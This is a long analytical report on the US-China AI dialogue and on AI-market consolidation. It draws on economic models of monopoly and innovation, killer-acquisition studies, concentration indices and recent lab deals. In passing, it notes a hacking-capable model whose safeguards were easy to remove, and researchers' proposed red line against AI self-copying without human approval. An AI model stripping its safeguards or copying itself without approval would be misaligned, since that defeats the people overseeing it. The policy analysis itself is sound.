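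Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a highly capable hacking model, with safeguards that were easy to remove. That is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the Seoul promise, but because Z.ai has not published a threshold, nobody can show that it crossed one. American companies can easily change their promises too, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause.

Chinese developers publish some safety work. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments on testing and transparency. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI released a framework for managing severe risks. DeepSeek included safety tests with its R1 paper in *Nature* that September. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades in its July 2025 safety index, but cautioned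 that Chinese companies rely less on voluntary policies because the state already regulates them. Those grades are more than a year old, and they measure disclosure better than how carefully engineers work.

Scientists have gone into more detail than governments. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They cannot bind any developer, but unauthorised self-copying is a much clearer trigger for a government warning than "an AI incident".

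China also wants a wider forum. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China had founded it by September 2026. The commerce ministry has offered members easier access to controlled Chinese technology for joint projects, so members gain commercially as well as getting a say in the rules. Asked whether the bilateral talks meant Beijing had adopted Washington's narrower approach, a foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios has said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules, while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

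### Whether talking reduces the danger

The best argument for the channel is that it lets a government explain an alarming event before the other side reacts. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were flying to help the USS Liberty, which Israel had attacked, and were not joining the Six-Day War. If American forces had boarded the Chinese cargo ship, a similar message might have helped.

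A 1971 agreement went further by requiring the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. Unlike the AI channel so far, the agreement was binding and specified which incidents had to be reported.

Contacts between the American and Chinese militaries have a worse record. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to get anyone in Beijing to answer. China cut off several military channels in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The Chinese government has often cut off contact during disputes, which is when a warning channel matters most.

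The AI talks have continued despite some friction. Chinese officials came to New York 12 days after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, and Xi met Trump three days after Washington tightened its chip controls in November. Both sides could see these disputes coming, so a sudden accident would test the talks more.

### Leaks and delay

Critics worry that talks will hand useful information to a rival. So far, the public record of the AI dialogue gives little support for this worry, because trade and finance officials have mostly discussed procedures. The risk will grow if engineers join and the exchanges become more useful.

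In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories exchanged methods for guarding and counting nuclear material. These methods would not have helped anyone build a warhead, but the exchange ended because a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. The distillation dispute could end cooperation on AI safety research in the same way.

The other worry is that one side will use talks to gain time. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a large series of tests, which it must have prepared during the talks. The AI dialogue has not given either side that opportunity, because neither has stopped anything. Within two months of the agreement, Washington tightened its chip controls and Beijing proposed its own export controls. Talks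 could still delay domestic rules if leaders used them as a substitute, and leaving "minimum guardrails" undefined would make that easy.

The delay argument would be much stronger against a joint pause. In 1963 the nuclear powers settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Outsiders can see a data centre and estimate its power use, but they cannot easily tell whether it is training a new model or running an existing one. A pause would therefore need inspectors, or monitoring equipment that both countries trusted, inside the data centres.

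## What economic theory says about consolidation and innovation

AI companies would probably find it easier to agree on precautions if there were fewer of them, and in Armstrong's model of the race, extra teams usually add to the danger. But consolidation could still do more harm than good if it also reduced invention. Economists have disagreed since the 1940s about whether it does, in large part because they make different assumptions about who can enter a market, how quickly rivals can copy an invention and what the inventor already sells.

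*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of the field, defines a company's incentive to innovate as the profit it would make with an invention minus the profit it would make without it. Consolidation can change either profit.

### Schumpeter's case for large firms

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter argued that large firms with some protection from competition are the most powerful source of progress. He thought price cuts among sellers of the same product mattered far less than competition from new products and methods, which destroy old businesses as they create new ones, a process he called creative destruction.

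A company that develops something new may spend heavily for years before it earns anything. If rivals could copy the result at once, the price would fall to the cost of production and the company would never recover its spending. Patents, secrecy and high entry costs give it time to recover that money. Schumpeter argued that such protection can speed up innovation, just as brakes let people drive cars faster.

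Large firms can also carry more risk. Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, thought monopolists had weaker reasons to invent, but he accepted that a corporation with many small research projects acts as its own insurer.

One of Schumpeter's examples was aluminium, which a single American company dominated from 1890 to 1929. Over that period the price fell by 88% and output rose from 30 tonnes to 103,400 tonnes. A dominant seller can evidently keep improving, but nobody can know what several competing aluminium companies would have done.

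Schumpeter's defense of dominant firms assumed that new competitors could challenge them. Three carmakers had more than 80% of American sales, but he thought they had to keep improving because new competitors would otherwise appear. Economists now call a market contestable when new firms can enter and displace the leaders, even if there are only a few leaders. His argument supports a merger much less when the merger removes the last likely challenger.

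### Arrow's complacent monopolist

Arrow compared two extremes. In the first, a monopolist is the only firm that can invent anything for its market. In the second, many firms sell the same product at cost, and an inventor can license an improvement to all of them. In both cases, nobody can copy the invention without paying.

Suppose customers buy Q units when the price is P = 100 − Q, and an invention cuts the cost of a unit from 60 to 50. A monopolist with unit cost c earns a profit of (100 − Q − c) × Q, which is highest when Q = (100 − c)/2.

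- Before the invention, the monopolist sells 20 units at 80 and earns 20 × (80 − 60) = 400.
- Afterwards, it sells 25 units at 75 and earns 25 × (75 − 50) = 625.

The monopolist gains 225 from the new method. In the competitive industry, the price starts at 60, customers buy 40 units and firms make no profit. The inventor would prefer a price of 75, but firms can still use the old method and sell at 60, so the inventor charges them 10 a unit for the new method and earns 40 × 10 = 400.

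The monopolist ends up with the larger profit, but the inventor gains more because the monopolist was already earning 400. If the research cost 300, the inventor would do it and the monopolist would not. Economists call this the replacement effect, because part of the monopolist's new profit only replaces its old profit.

The effect depends on the size of the invention:

| Unit cost after the invention | Secure monopolist's gain | Competitive inventor's gain | Inventor's gain ÷ monopolist's |
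|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 225 | 400 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 1.2 |

Once the new cost falls below 20, the most profitable price is under 60, so the old method no longer limits what the inventor can charge. Arrow called such an invention drastic. The monopolist's disadvantage is then exactly the 400 it used to earn, which matters less when the gain is very large.

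Even the competitive inventor has too little incentive from society's point of view. Customers would gain 450 if they could buy at the new cost of 50 instead of 60, but the inventor earns only 400.

Arrow analysed innovations that lower the cost of making an existing product. With new products, it is harder to say whether a monopolist or a new competitor has the stronger incentive to innovate, because a monopolist can sell the old and new versions side by side and charge more to customers who want the better one. In one model in *Product Innovation Incentives*, the monopolist has the stronger incentive whenever the new product is of higher quality. According to Gilbert, the competitor has the stronger incentive if the new product makes the old one obsolete. Both situations occur in AI. Labs sell small, cheap models alongside large ones, but few customers will pay the original price for a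 model that was the best a year ago.

### Paying to keep an entrant out

In Arrow's model, no one else's invention threatens the monopolist. In 1982, Gilbert and David Newbery asked what would happen if an outsider could get the patent instead. In the same example, an entrant with a cost of 50 would sell 40 units at just under 60 and earn 400, while the monopolist, with a cost of 60, would sell nothing. The patent is therefore worth 625 to the monopolist, which would earn nothing without it. If the patent goes to whoever spends more, the monopolist can win by spending slightly more than the 400 it is worth to the entrant.

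Lower costs account for 225 of the 625, and the other 400 is existing profit that the monopolist protects. So a threat of entry can make a monopolist invest more than Arrow expected, but customers pay 75 if the monopolist wins and 60 if the entrant does. If the invention cut the cost to 10, it would be worth 2,025 to either firm, and the monopolist would have no reason to outbid the entrant.

This result depends on the bigger spender being sure to win. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) showed that when success is uncertain, as it is in research, an incumbent may invest less than a challenger. The incumbent keeps its old profit until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. Gilbert replies that this holds for drastic inventions but can fail when the old technology is a close substitute for the new one. In some numerical examples, the incumbent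 then invests more than twice as much as the entrant.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that companies can sell patents. If they can, an entrant that is better at research wins the race, and the incumbent does not try to outspend it. But the incumbent may buy the patent afterwards, since it is worth 625 to the incumbent and 400 to the entrant. Buying the entrant has the same effect.

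A leader may also discourage rivals simply by being ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* criticises earlier models as too extreme, because in them either past research gave no lead or the smallest lead decided everything. Gilbert describes the cases in between. If experience counts and research is predictable, a follower that is far enough behind gives up, and the leader need not hurry. When luck plays a larger part, followers can catch up, and they sometimes work harder than a leader that is relying on its past research.

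### The inverted U

Schumpeter and Arrow can both be right if competition affects close rivals and distant followers differently. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models industries with two firms each, which are either level or one step apart. Suppose the leader earns 10 and the follower earns nothing. Level firms each earn 4 if they compete gently and 1 if they compete hard.

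| | Gentle competition | Hard competition |
|---|---|---|
| Level firm's gain from pulling ahead | 6 | 9 |
| Follower's gain from catching up | 4 | 1 |

Hard competition therefore gives firms that are level with their rivals more reason to innovate and gives followers less. The effect on the whole economy depends on how many industries have level firms. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to pull ahead, so industries stay level for a long time and more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is intense, one firm soon pulls ahead in most industries and the followers see little point in catching up, so more competition slows innovation. As competition increases, innovation therefore rises and then falls, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

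Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on 311 listed British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that other patents cited often, and competition by profit margins. Innovation peaked at a margin of about 5%, close to that of the median industry. Successful inventions can themselves reduce competition, but the researchers still found the curve when they used changes in competition caused by privatisations, European trade reforms and competition rulings, which affected industries at different times.

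Later studies have produced mixed results. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) cites support for the curve from Switzerland, the Netherlands, France and South Africa. But a study of American companies found that innovation fell as competition increased, and one of Spanish companies found that innovation rose. Another study re-estimated the original model and found a positive relationship between competition and innovation before 1982, when the United States set up a specialised patent court, and no relationship afterwards.

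Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the curve has held up reasonably well, and that more competition usually goes with more innovation. Griffith helped write the 2005 paper, so she is judging her own work. Two of its other authors, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. The prize was for their broader theory of growth through creative destruction (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, 2025), so it does not settle the argument about the curve.

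Even if the curve is right, it gives little support to large mergers. The mergers that competition authorities contest most strongly are usually in markets with little competition, where losing another competitor would probably reduce innovation.

### The value of separate attempts

Consolidation also changes how many separate attempts an industry makes. Suppose five labs each have a 20% chance of a certain breakthrough, and one lab's luck has no effect on another's. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

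1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

If five labs each have an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5 = 67%. With two such labs, it is 1 − 0.8^2 = 36%. If the five merged into two, each new lab would need about a 43% chance of success to keep the overall chance at 67%, found by solving 1 − (1 − p)^2 = 0.67.

Pooling compute might raise each lab's chance of a breakthrough enough. If the two labs split the compute of the original five equally, each has 2.5 times as much as before and needs its chance to rise about 2.1 times to match the five. Its chance could rise further if the breakthrough takes one huge training run that none of the five had enough compute for. But if each lab puts everything into one project and extra compute brings quickly diminishing returns, the two will be less likely than the five to make the breakthrough.

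The calculation also assumes independent attempts. If both merged labs have a 43% chance but use the same method, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance of a success is 43%, not 67%. Five separate labs can also rely on the same method. Suppose that method has a 40% chance of being sound, and each lab gets a sound method to work half the time. Each lab still has a 20% chance of success, but the five together have only 39%, and two would have 30%. The merger then lowers the chance by about nine percentage points instead of 31. But even unlimited compute could not raise the chance above 40% unless somebody tried a different method.

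Arrow thought variety was most valuable early in research, when nobody knows which approach will work. A large company can pay for several approaches, but one group of managers then decides which to drop.

Separate attempts can also waste money. With five independent labs, there is a 26% chance that two or more make the same breakthrough. Customers may still gain if those labs then compete on price.

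In a comment on Arrow's paper, the economist Charles Hitch described how the American military had handled this problem. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies built prototypes at their own expense and the Army Air Corps tested them against one another. By the early 1960s, a new aircraft or missile could cost $500 million to $2 billion to develop, so the Air Force usually chose one company based on its drawings. Hitch argued that this rewarded optimistic promises and removed competitive pressure once the Air Force had chosen a winner.

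### What happened after mergers in other industries

An incumbent may buy a start-up to stop its invention. In the earlier example, suppose a start-up needs to spend another 300 to finish the invention that cuts the unit cost to 50. An independent start-up would finish it, because it expects to earn 400. An incumbent monopolist that bought the start-up would not, because the invention would add only 225 to its profit. But the monopolist would lose its existing profit of 400 if the start-up succeeded. It would therefore pay up to 400 for a project that is worth only 100 to the start-up, then close it. Customers would keep paying 80 instead of 60.

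Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for such deals in the drug industry. They tracked more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies across about 25 years, including after projects changed owners. Acquired projects were 23.4% less likely to continue if the buyer already had a drug, on sale or in development, that treated the same kind of disease in the same way than if it had no such drug. Before the takeovers, the two groups of projects had progressed at similar rates.

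The drop was concentrated where the buyer's drug had few competitors and years left on its patent, because a new drug would cost the buyer most there. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the value at which companies had to notify the American antitrust authorities. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the takeovers, or about 46 to 63 a year, were killer acquisitions.

The researchers could not observe the buyers' motives, so they tested other explanations. The result held for start-ups with a single drug, so the buyers were not just keeping the best of several projects. Only 22% of the start-ups' inventors went to work for the buyer, and they did not become more productive there, so the deals do not look like a way to put talented staff to better use.

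Some doubt remains because buyers chose their targets, and a company that already sells a similar drug may be quicker to see that a new one will fail. The effect on society is also uncertain, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because the hope of a profitable sale encourages people to found start-ups. That hope may also lead founders to work on whatever an incumbent would buy.

The estimate may not apply to technology companies. The economists Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch later examined 175 acquisitions that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft made from 2015 to 2017, and found only one possible killer acquisition. The buyers shut down most of the acquired products, but apparently to use the technology or staff elsewhere.

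The findings of broader studies also differ. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies that found less innovation after mergers and one that found more at companies bought by multinationals. Griffith and Van Reenen describe research showing that innovation increased substantially after the American government broke up the telephone company AT&T. They also describe a study that found members of American cartels innovated more while the cartel lasted. The study's explanation, that the companies had more money for research, fits Schumpeter's argument.

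Gilbert found modest evidence that large firms gain more from cheaper processes, since they can apply the saving to more output. Likewise, an AI lab that cuts the cost of producing a token saves more if it has more users. He found little evidence that monopoly encourages new products, and some evidence that competition does.

Rules that protect start-ups from incumbents do not always increase innovation. Segal and Whinston (2005) point out in *Antitrust in Innovative Industries* that such rules raise the profits of new entrants but lower those of incumbents that stay in the market. A successful entrant becomes an incumbent, so the same rules reduce what it can expect to earn later.

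### How AI differs from the textbook cases

Training a leading model costs a great deal before it brings in any revenue. Suppose the labs in a market together earn 100 before training costs, shared equally, and each must spend 15 on training. At most six can cover their costs. If stronger competition cuts their total earnings to 60, only four can, and if training costs then double, only two can. High fixed costs can therefore reduce the number of labs without any merger, and blocking a merger may not save a lab that cannot afford to train its next model. This supports Schumpeter's argument, but less so where efficient designs let newcomers train good models cheaply.

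Fast copying can reverse Arrow's ranking. If every firm could copy the invention in the example at once, the price would fall to 50 and the inventor would earn nothing, while a secure monopolist would still gain 225. If instead the invention is useful for 12 months and rivals copy it after m months, the inventor earns 400 × m/12, which is more than 225 only if m is above 6.75. Chinese developers lag American ones by four to eight months, a range that includes this threshold. The profits are hypothetical, so the exact threshold means little, but a difference of a few months could determine which market structure gives the stronger incentive.

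Copying can also help innovation. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, easier copying keeps firms level more of the time, and level firms respond most strongly to competition.

Free published weights limit what a dominant lab can charge, much as the old method limits the inventor's price in Arrow's example. If customers can run a free model that is nearly as good, even the only seller of closed models has little existing profit to lose. Its gain from the next invention is then closer to 400 than to 225, at least until the free models catch up.

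Published weights also make further research cheaper. Anysphere, for instance, could build its coding model on Moonshot's base model instead of training its own. Arrow called information the main input to invention apart from the inventor's talent, and argued that society benefits most when information is free. But he also saw that giving it away does not repay whoever produced it.

Finally, a merger between American labs does not remove their foreign competitors. Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist can prevent entry by winning a single patent, but an American lab that bought every American start-up would still face DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Any 400 it paid to shelve an invention would be wasted if a Chinese developer released the same improvement a month later.

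Aghion and colleagues avoided measures of concentration based only on British data because many British firms operated in international markets. Counting only American labs could mislead in the same way, since they also face foreign competitors. But foreign developers compete with American labs only where customers can use the foreign models. Schumpeter doubted that monopolies could last long unless "buttressed by public authority". A merger of leading American labs would probably do more harm if the US government also kept Chinese models out.

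## What the AI market shows about consolidation and innovation

The AI industry has four layers: chips, the cloud data centres that rent them out, models, and the applications built on models. A few firms dominate chips and cloud. A few also take most of the revenue from models, but newcomers, several of them Chinese, keep releasing models that are nearly as good as the leaders' at lower prices. Since a market with few sellers can still be open to new ones, concentration and contestability need to be measured separately.

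### How concentrated each layer is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the score for language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13% within 18 months. The paper classes the market as moderately concentrated, which fits an older US threshold of 2,500 for high concentration. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, however, any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

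The index is much higher when based on revenue, at about 4,400 in September 2026 for Anthropic, OpenAI and the six Chinese developers that Epoch AI studied. That figure is too high for the whole market because it leaves out Google, but it shows how much the index depends on what one counts.

Business spending on language models has become more concentrated, even though the leader has changed. Anthropic's share rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27% and Google's rose from 7% to 21%. Their combined share rose from 69% to 88%. Only 11% of business teams changed provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from their existing provider. A newcomer with a better model may therefore win few of its rivals' existing customers.

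The chip and cloud markets are even more concentrated. Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. Both figures are old, and the first omits the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

A large existing customer base has helped sellers of AI applications less than many people expected. Microsoft sells 450 million paid business subscriptions to its office software, but only 15 million customers, about 3% of that number, were paying for its Copilot assistant in January 2026. Its share of paying AI users fell from 18.8% to 11.5%, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026).

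### What the OECD measured

The chip and cloud shares come from *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 brief by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The brief's main contribution is a way to measure competition among models without sales data. The OECD scores each model's quality with a weighted average of common tests and records its API price per token. It then finds the cheapest model at each level of quality and calls this set of models the AI Economic Frontier.

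Suppose model A scores 60 and costs $1 per million tokens, B scores 70 and costs $2, and C scores 65 and costs $3. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because B scores higher and costs less.

Over three years, the number of developers with a model on the frontier rose from two to eight, including large technology companies and specialised newcomers from the United States and China. Most developers stayed on the frontier for only a few months at a time. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of companies developing language models rose from nine to 47, and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80% over the same 27 months, or by roughly half each year.

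This is good evidence that entry was possible, but it is a less precise measure of quality. Developers can tune cheap models to well-known tests, as GLM-5.2's weak result on CAISI's private test suggests, so the frontier probably overstates the quality of some of the models on it.

### Why falling prices do not settle the question

The cost of a finished task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used. AI agents use many more tokens than chatbots do. If tokens cost a fifth as much but an agent uses 20 times as many, the task costs four times as much.

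Prices can also fall under a monopoly. In Arrow's example, a monopolist whose costs fell by 10 cut its price by 5, so it earned more on each unit. AI developers' costs have also fallen quickly because of better chips and more efficient designs, so some of the 80% price drop would probably have happened with fewer competitors.

Investors may be paying for part of the fall in prices. OpenAI has committed to spend an estimated $1 trillion or more on infrastructure over ten years, according to S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026). That averages at least $100 billion a year, about two and a half times OpenAI's annualised revenue in September 2026. If weaker sellers run out of money, the survivors could raise prices.

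The OECD worries most about inputs. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasters expected $660 billion in 2026. A model developer can reach the frontier and still depend on Nvidia for chips and on a cloud company that sells a competing model. In a January 2025 study of partnerships including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, FTC staff (2025) warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to change cloud provider and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers.

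### How large firms absorb smaller ones

Nvidia's deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, is the largest licence-and-hire deal so far. In December 2025, Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several of its executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. Méndez of Reuters put the price at $17 billion, but it is usually reported as $20 billion.

By August 2026, Nvidia had announced full production of a product based on the technology, called Groq 3 LPX, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Groq still runs a cloud service, but investors valued the company at $3.5 billion in August, half its value before the deal. The deal probably brought Groq's designs to more customers than Groq could have reached alone. It also left customers who want an alternative to Nvidia with a weaker one.

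Nvidia used the same structure for Enfabrica, which makes equipment that connects chips, and for Poolside, which develops coding models. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay Poolside $6 billion to license its model-building software, and to offer jobs to 109 of its staff. Poolside had already given up on building frontier models. In a letter to investors, quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*, Poolside said it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 chips and failed. It expected the next year's leading models to need clusters more than ten times as large.

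Several other absorbed firms were also in trouble beforehand:

- xAI had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue when SpaceX bought it in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). Elon Musk controlled both companies, so the merger removed no independent competitor. After job cuts and restructurings, the lab released Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 in August.
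- Aleph Alpha, once Germany's best-known AI start-up, gave up the race for ever-larger language models in September 2024. In April 2026 Canada's Cohere announced that it would take the company over, in a deal that valued the two together at about $20 billion, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*.
- Windsurf, a coding start-up, had been in talks to sell itself to OpenAI for $3 billion, but the talks collapsed. Google then paid a reported $2.4 billion for a licence and key staff, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest for about $250 million.

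Blocking these deals would probably not have produced another frontier lab, except perhaps at Windsurf, which had attracted several bidders. The Windsurf deals also show that buyers value the licence and the people more than the product and the company, since Google paid nearly ten times as much for the first two as Cognition paid for the rest.

Larger surveys found a similar pattern, with some evidence of lost products. In *Big Tech's AI Shopping Spree*, Çavuş counted at least 25 purchases by large technology firms in 2025, 15 of them in AI-related markets. Five of the 25 acquired companies stopped some or all of their services, though these were not necessarily killer acquisitions. S&P Global found that nine of the 14 start-ups that had led generative AI in early 2024 had stalled, though the number of private AI companies worth over $1 billion had reached 239. Funding went mainly to the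 biggest labs and to young specialists, leaving the companies in between short of money.

The leading labs buy companies too. OpenAI made eight acquisitions in 2025 and six more by late March 2026, according to Pipeline Road's *OpenAI's 2026 Acquisitions Approach 2025 Levels* (2026). Two of the latest, Astral and Promptfoo, make open-source tools that developers also use with other labs' models.

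### When a neutral supplier changes hands

Some of the clearest damage occurred where the acquired firm had served competing labs. Scale AI prepared training data for many of them, and Google was its largest customer. *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit* (Siegel Singh, 2026) describes how Google and OpenAI ended their contracts with Scale AI after Meta took a 49% stake in 2025, because they feared that Meta would learn about their work. Scale AI kept operating but became much less useful to the rest of the industry.

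Anysphere's Cursor had a milder version of this problem. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would withdraw its models from Cursor and proposed 12 November as the end date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company was not confident that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms, since Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because it competes with SpaceX.

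The loss to users was small. Cursor's co-founder said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of its traffic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*, and Anthropic kept Claude available. Anthropic has its own reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX, which it pays about $15 billion a year for compute, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. The purchase also gave Cursor's engineers access to far more chips, which should help them build better models.

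Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face matters more, because so many developers depend on Hugging Face's model library. Nvidia announced the $12.93 billion deal on 3 September 2026 and promised to keep the platform open and neutral between chipmakers. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that this promise will be central to the antitrust reviews. Nvidia has little reason to remove popular models, since people run most of them on its chips. It has more reason to make them slightly harder to run on rival chips, which regulators would find difficult to detect.

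### How regulators responded

Merger law gives regulators the most power over a deal before it closes. In the United States, companies must report large purchases and wait for clearance. A non-exclusive licence avoids this requirement because the start-up keeps control of its technology and can license it to others. The start-up's staff are also free to change employers. To treat a deal that combines a licence with hiring as a merger, regulators have to show that the two together amount to a purchase.

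The US Justice Department began investigating the Groq deal soon after Nvidia announced it. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department could seek fines but is unlikely to unwind the deal. A reversal would achieve little by that point, since no court can order engineers to return to their old employer. The FTC is investigating similar arrangements, and *Can Your Deal Withstand Heightened FTC and DOJ "Killer Acquisition" Scrutiny?* (Hoppe, 2026) describes officials' growing suspicion of small AI purchases that once attracted little notice.

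Britain's competition authority has gone further. In 2024 it ruled that Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection AI's staff counted as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor. The European Commission reviews fewer deals. Çavuş counted 25 purchases in 2025, and the buyers notified the Commission of only one, Google's takeover of the security company Wiz. China's government has also intervened in Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus, though more over technology exports than competition.

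Siegel Singh argues that licence-and-hire deals will discourage future start-ups, because founders and investors get paid while ordinary employees may get little. She also expects venture capital to suffer, but her argument about employees is more convincing. Poolside planned to pay its entire $6 billion licence fee to its investors, and the prospect of such a payout gives investors more reason to fund similar start-ups.

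### Whether China's field is narrowing

Revenue is less concentrated among Chinese AI developers than among American ones. ByteDance, the largest of the six Chinese developers that Epoch AI studied, earned about 37% of their total revenue in September 2026. Some Chinese developers have still dropped out. By early 2025, one prominent start-up, 01.AI, had stopped training very large models, and another, Baichuan, had turned to medicine. According to Osawa, new entrants have more than replaced the companies that left.

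Most of the young companies lose money, so their survival depends on who funds them. Before it listed in Hong Kong, Z.ai reported losing 2.4 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025. MiniMax lost $512 million on revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of that year, though changes in the accounting value of its shares made up much of the loss. Listing gave both companies money that a private start-up would have had to seek from a larger firm.

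State money has a similar effect. In March 2025, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into Z.ai. Chinese cities compete to host promising companies, which tends to keep more of them in business than a purely commercial market would. This can preserve variety, but it can also keep engineers and scarce chips in companies that have little to offer.

Large Chinese firms also take stakes in smaller ones. In its 2024 financial year, Alibaba paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot, much as Microsoft invested in OpenAI. Counting Alibaba and Moonshot as independent competitors therefore overstates the number of separate decision-makers. The number of developers has not fallen so far, but it could fall quickly if many share prices dropped as sharply as Z.ai's did in July 2026, because unprofitable companies would then find it harder to raise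 money.

### The market without Chinese developers

One way to test whether Chinese entry offsets consolidation is to remove it on paper. If DeepSeek had never existed and its 13% of the market had gone to the other sellers in proportion to their size, the concentration index for early 2026 would have been:

(2,086 − 13²) ÷ 0.87² ≈ 2,530

That is about a fifth higher than the actual score. Removing all six Chinese developers from the revenue data similarly raises the index from about 4,400 to 5,300. These calculations hold everything else constant, which is unrealistic because the remaining companies would have set different prices and other newcomers might have appeared.

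Competition from Chinese developers has probably lowered prices, but the effect is easy to exaggerate. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) reports that when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it offered access at about a tenth of the price of other leading models. But American developers were already cutting prices. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 15 cents for the smaller GPT-4o mini in July 2024, six months before R1.

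Customers also respond only weakly to price. *State of AI* (2026) compared models on the marketplace OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This comparison understates how much use would rise if a single model became cheaper, because cheaper models are often worse. But OpenRouter's customers are software developers who can switch easily, as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out, so large companies with negotiated contracts probably respond even less to price. Competition from Chinese developers therefore seems to limit American labs' prices more for routine work than for their best models.

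Chinese competition has had a clearer effect on openness. In August 2026 Meta decided to publish its flagship model, Muse Spark 1.2, which could give customers an alternative to popular Chinese models, according to a news item in The Information's *Why Nvidia Is Trying To Develop The World’s Best Open-Source AI Models*. Nvidia was also working on a very large open model. China was not their only reason, because Meta had published models long before DeepSeek was well known, and Nvidia sells more chips when any open model becomes popular. But without Chinese models, companies such as Airbnb and Anysphere would have had to build on weaker open models or pay for closed ones.

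### Whether cheap models reduce the return on research

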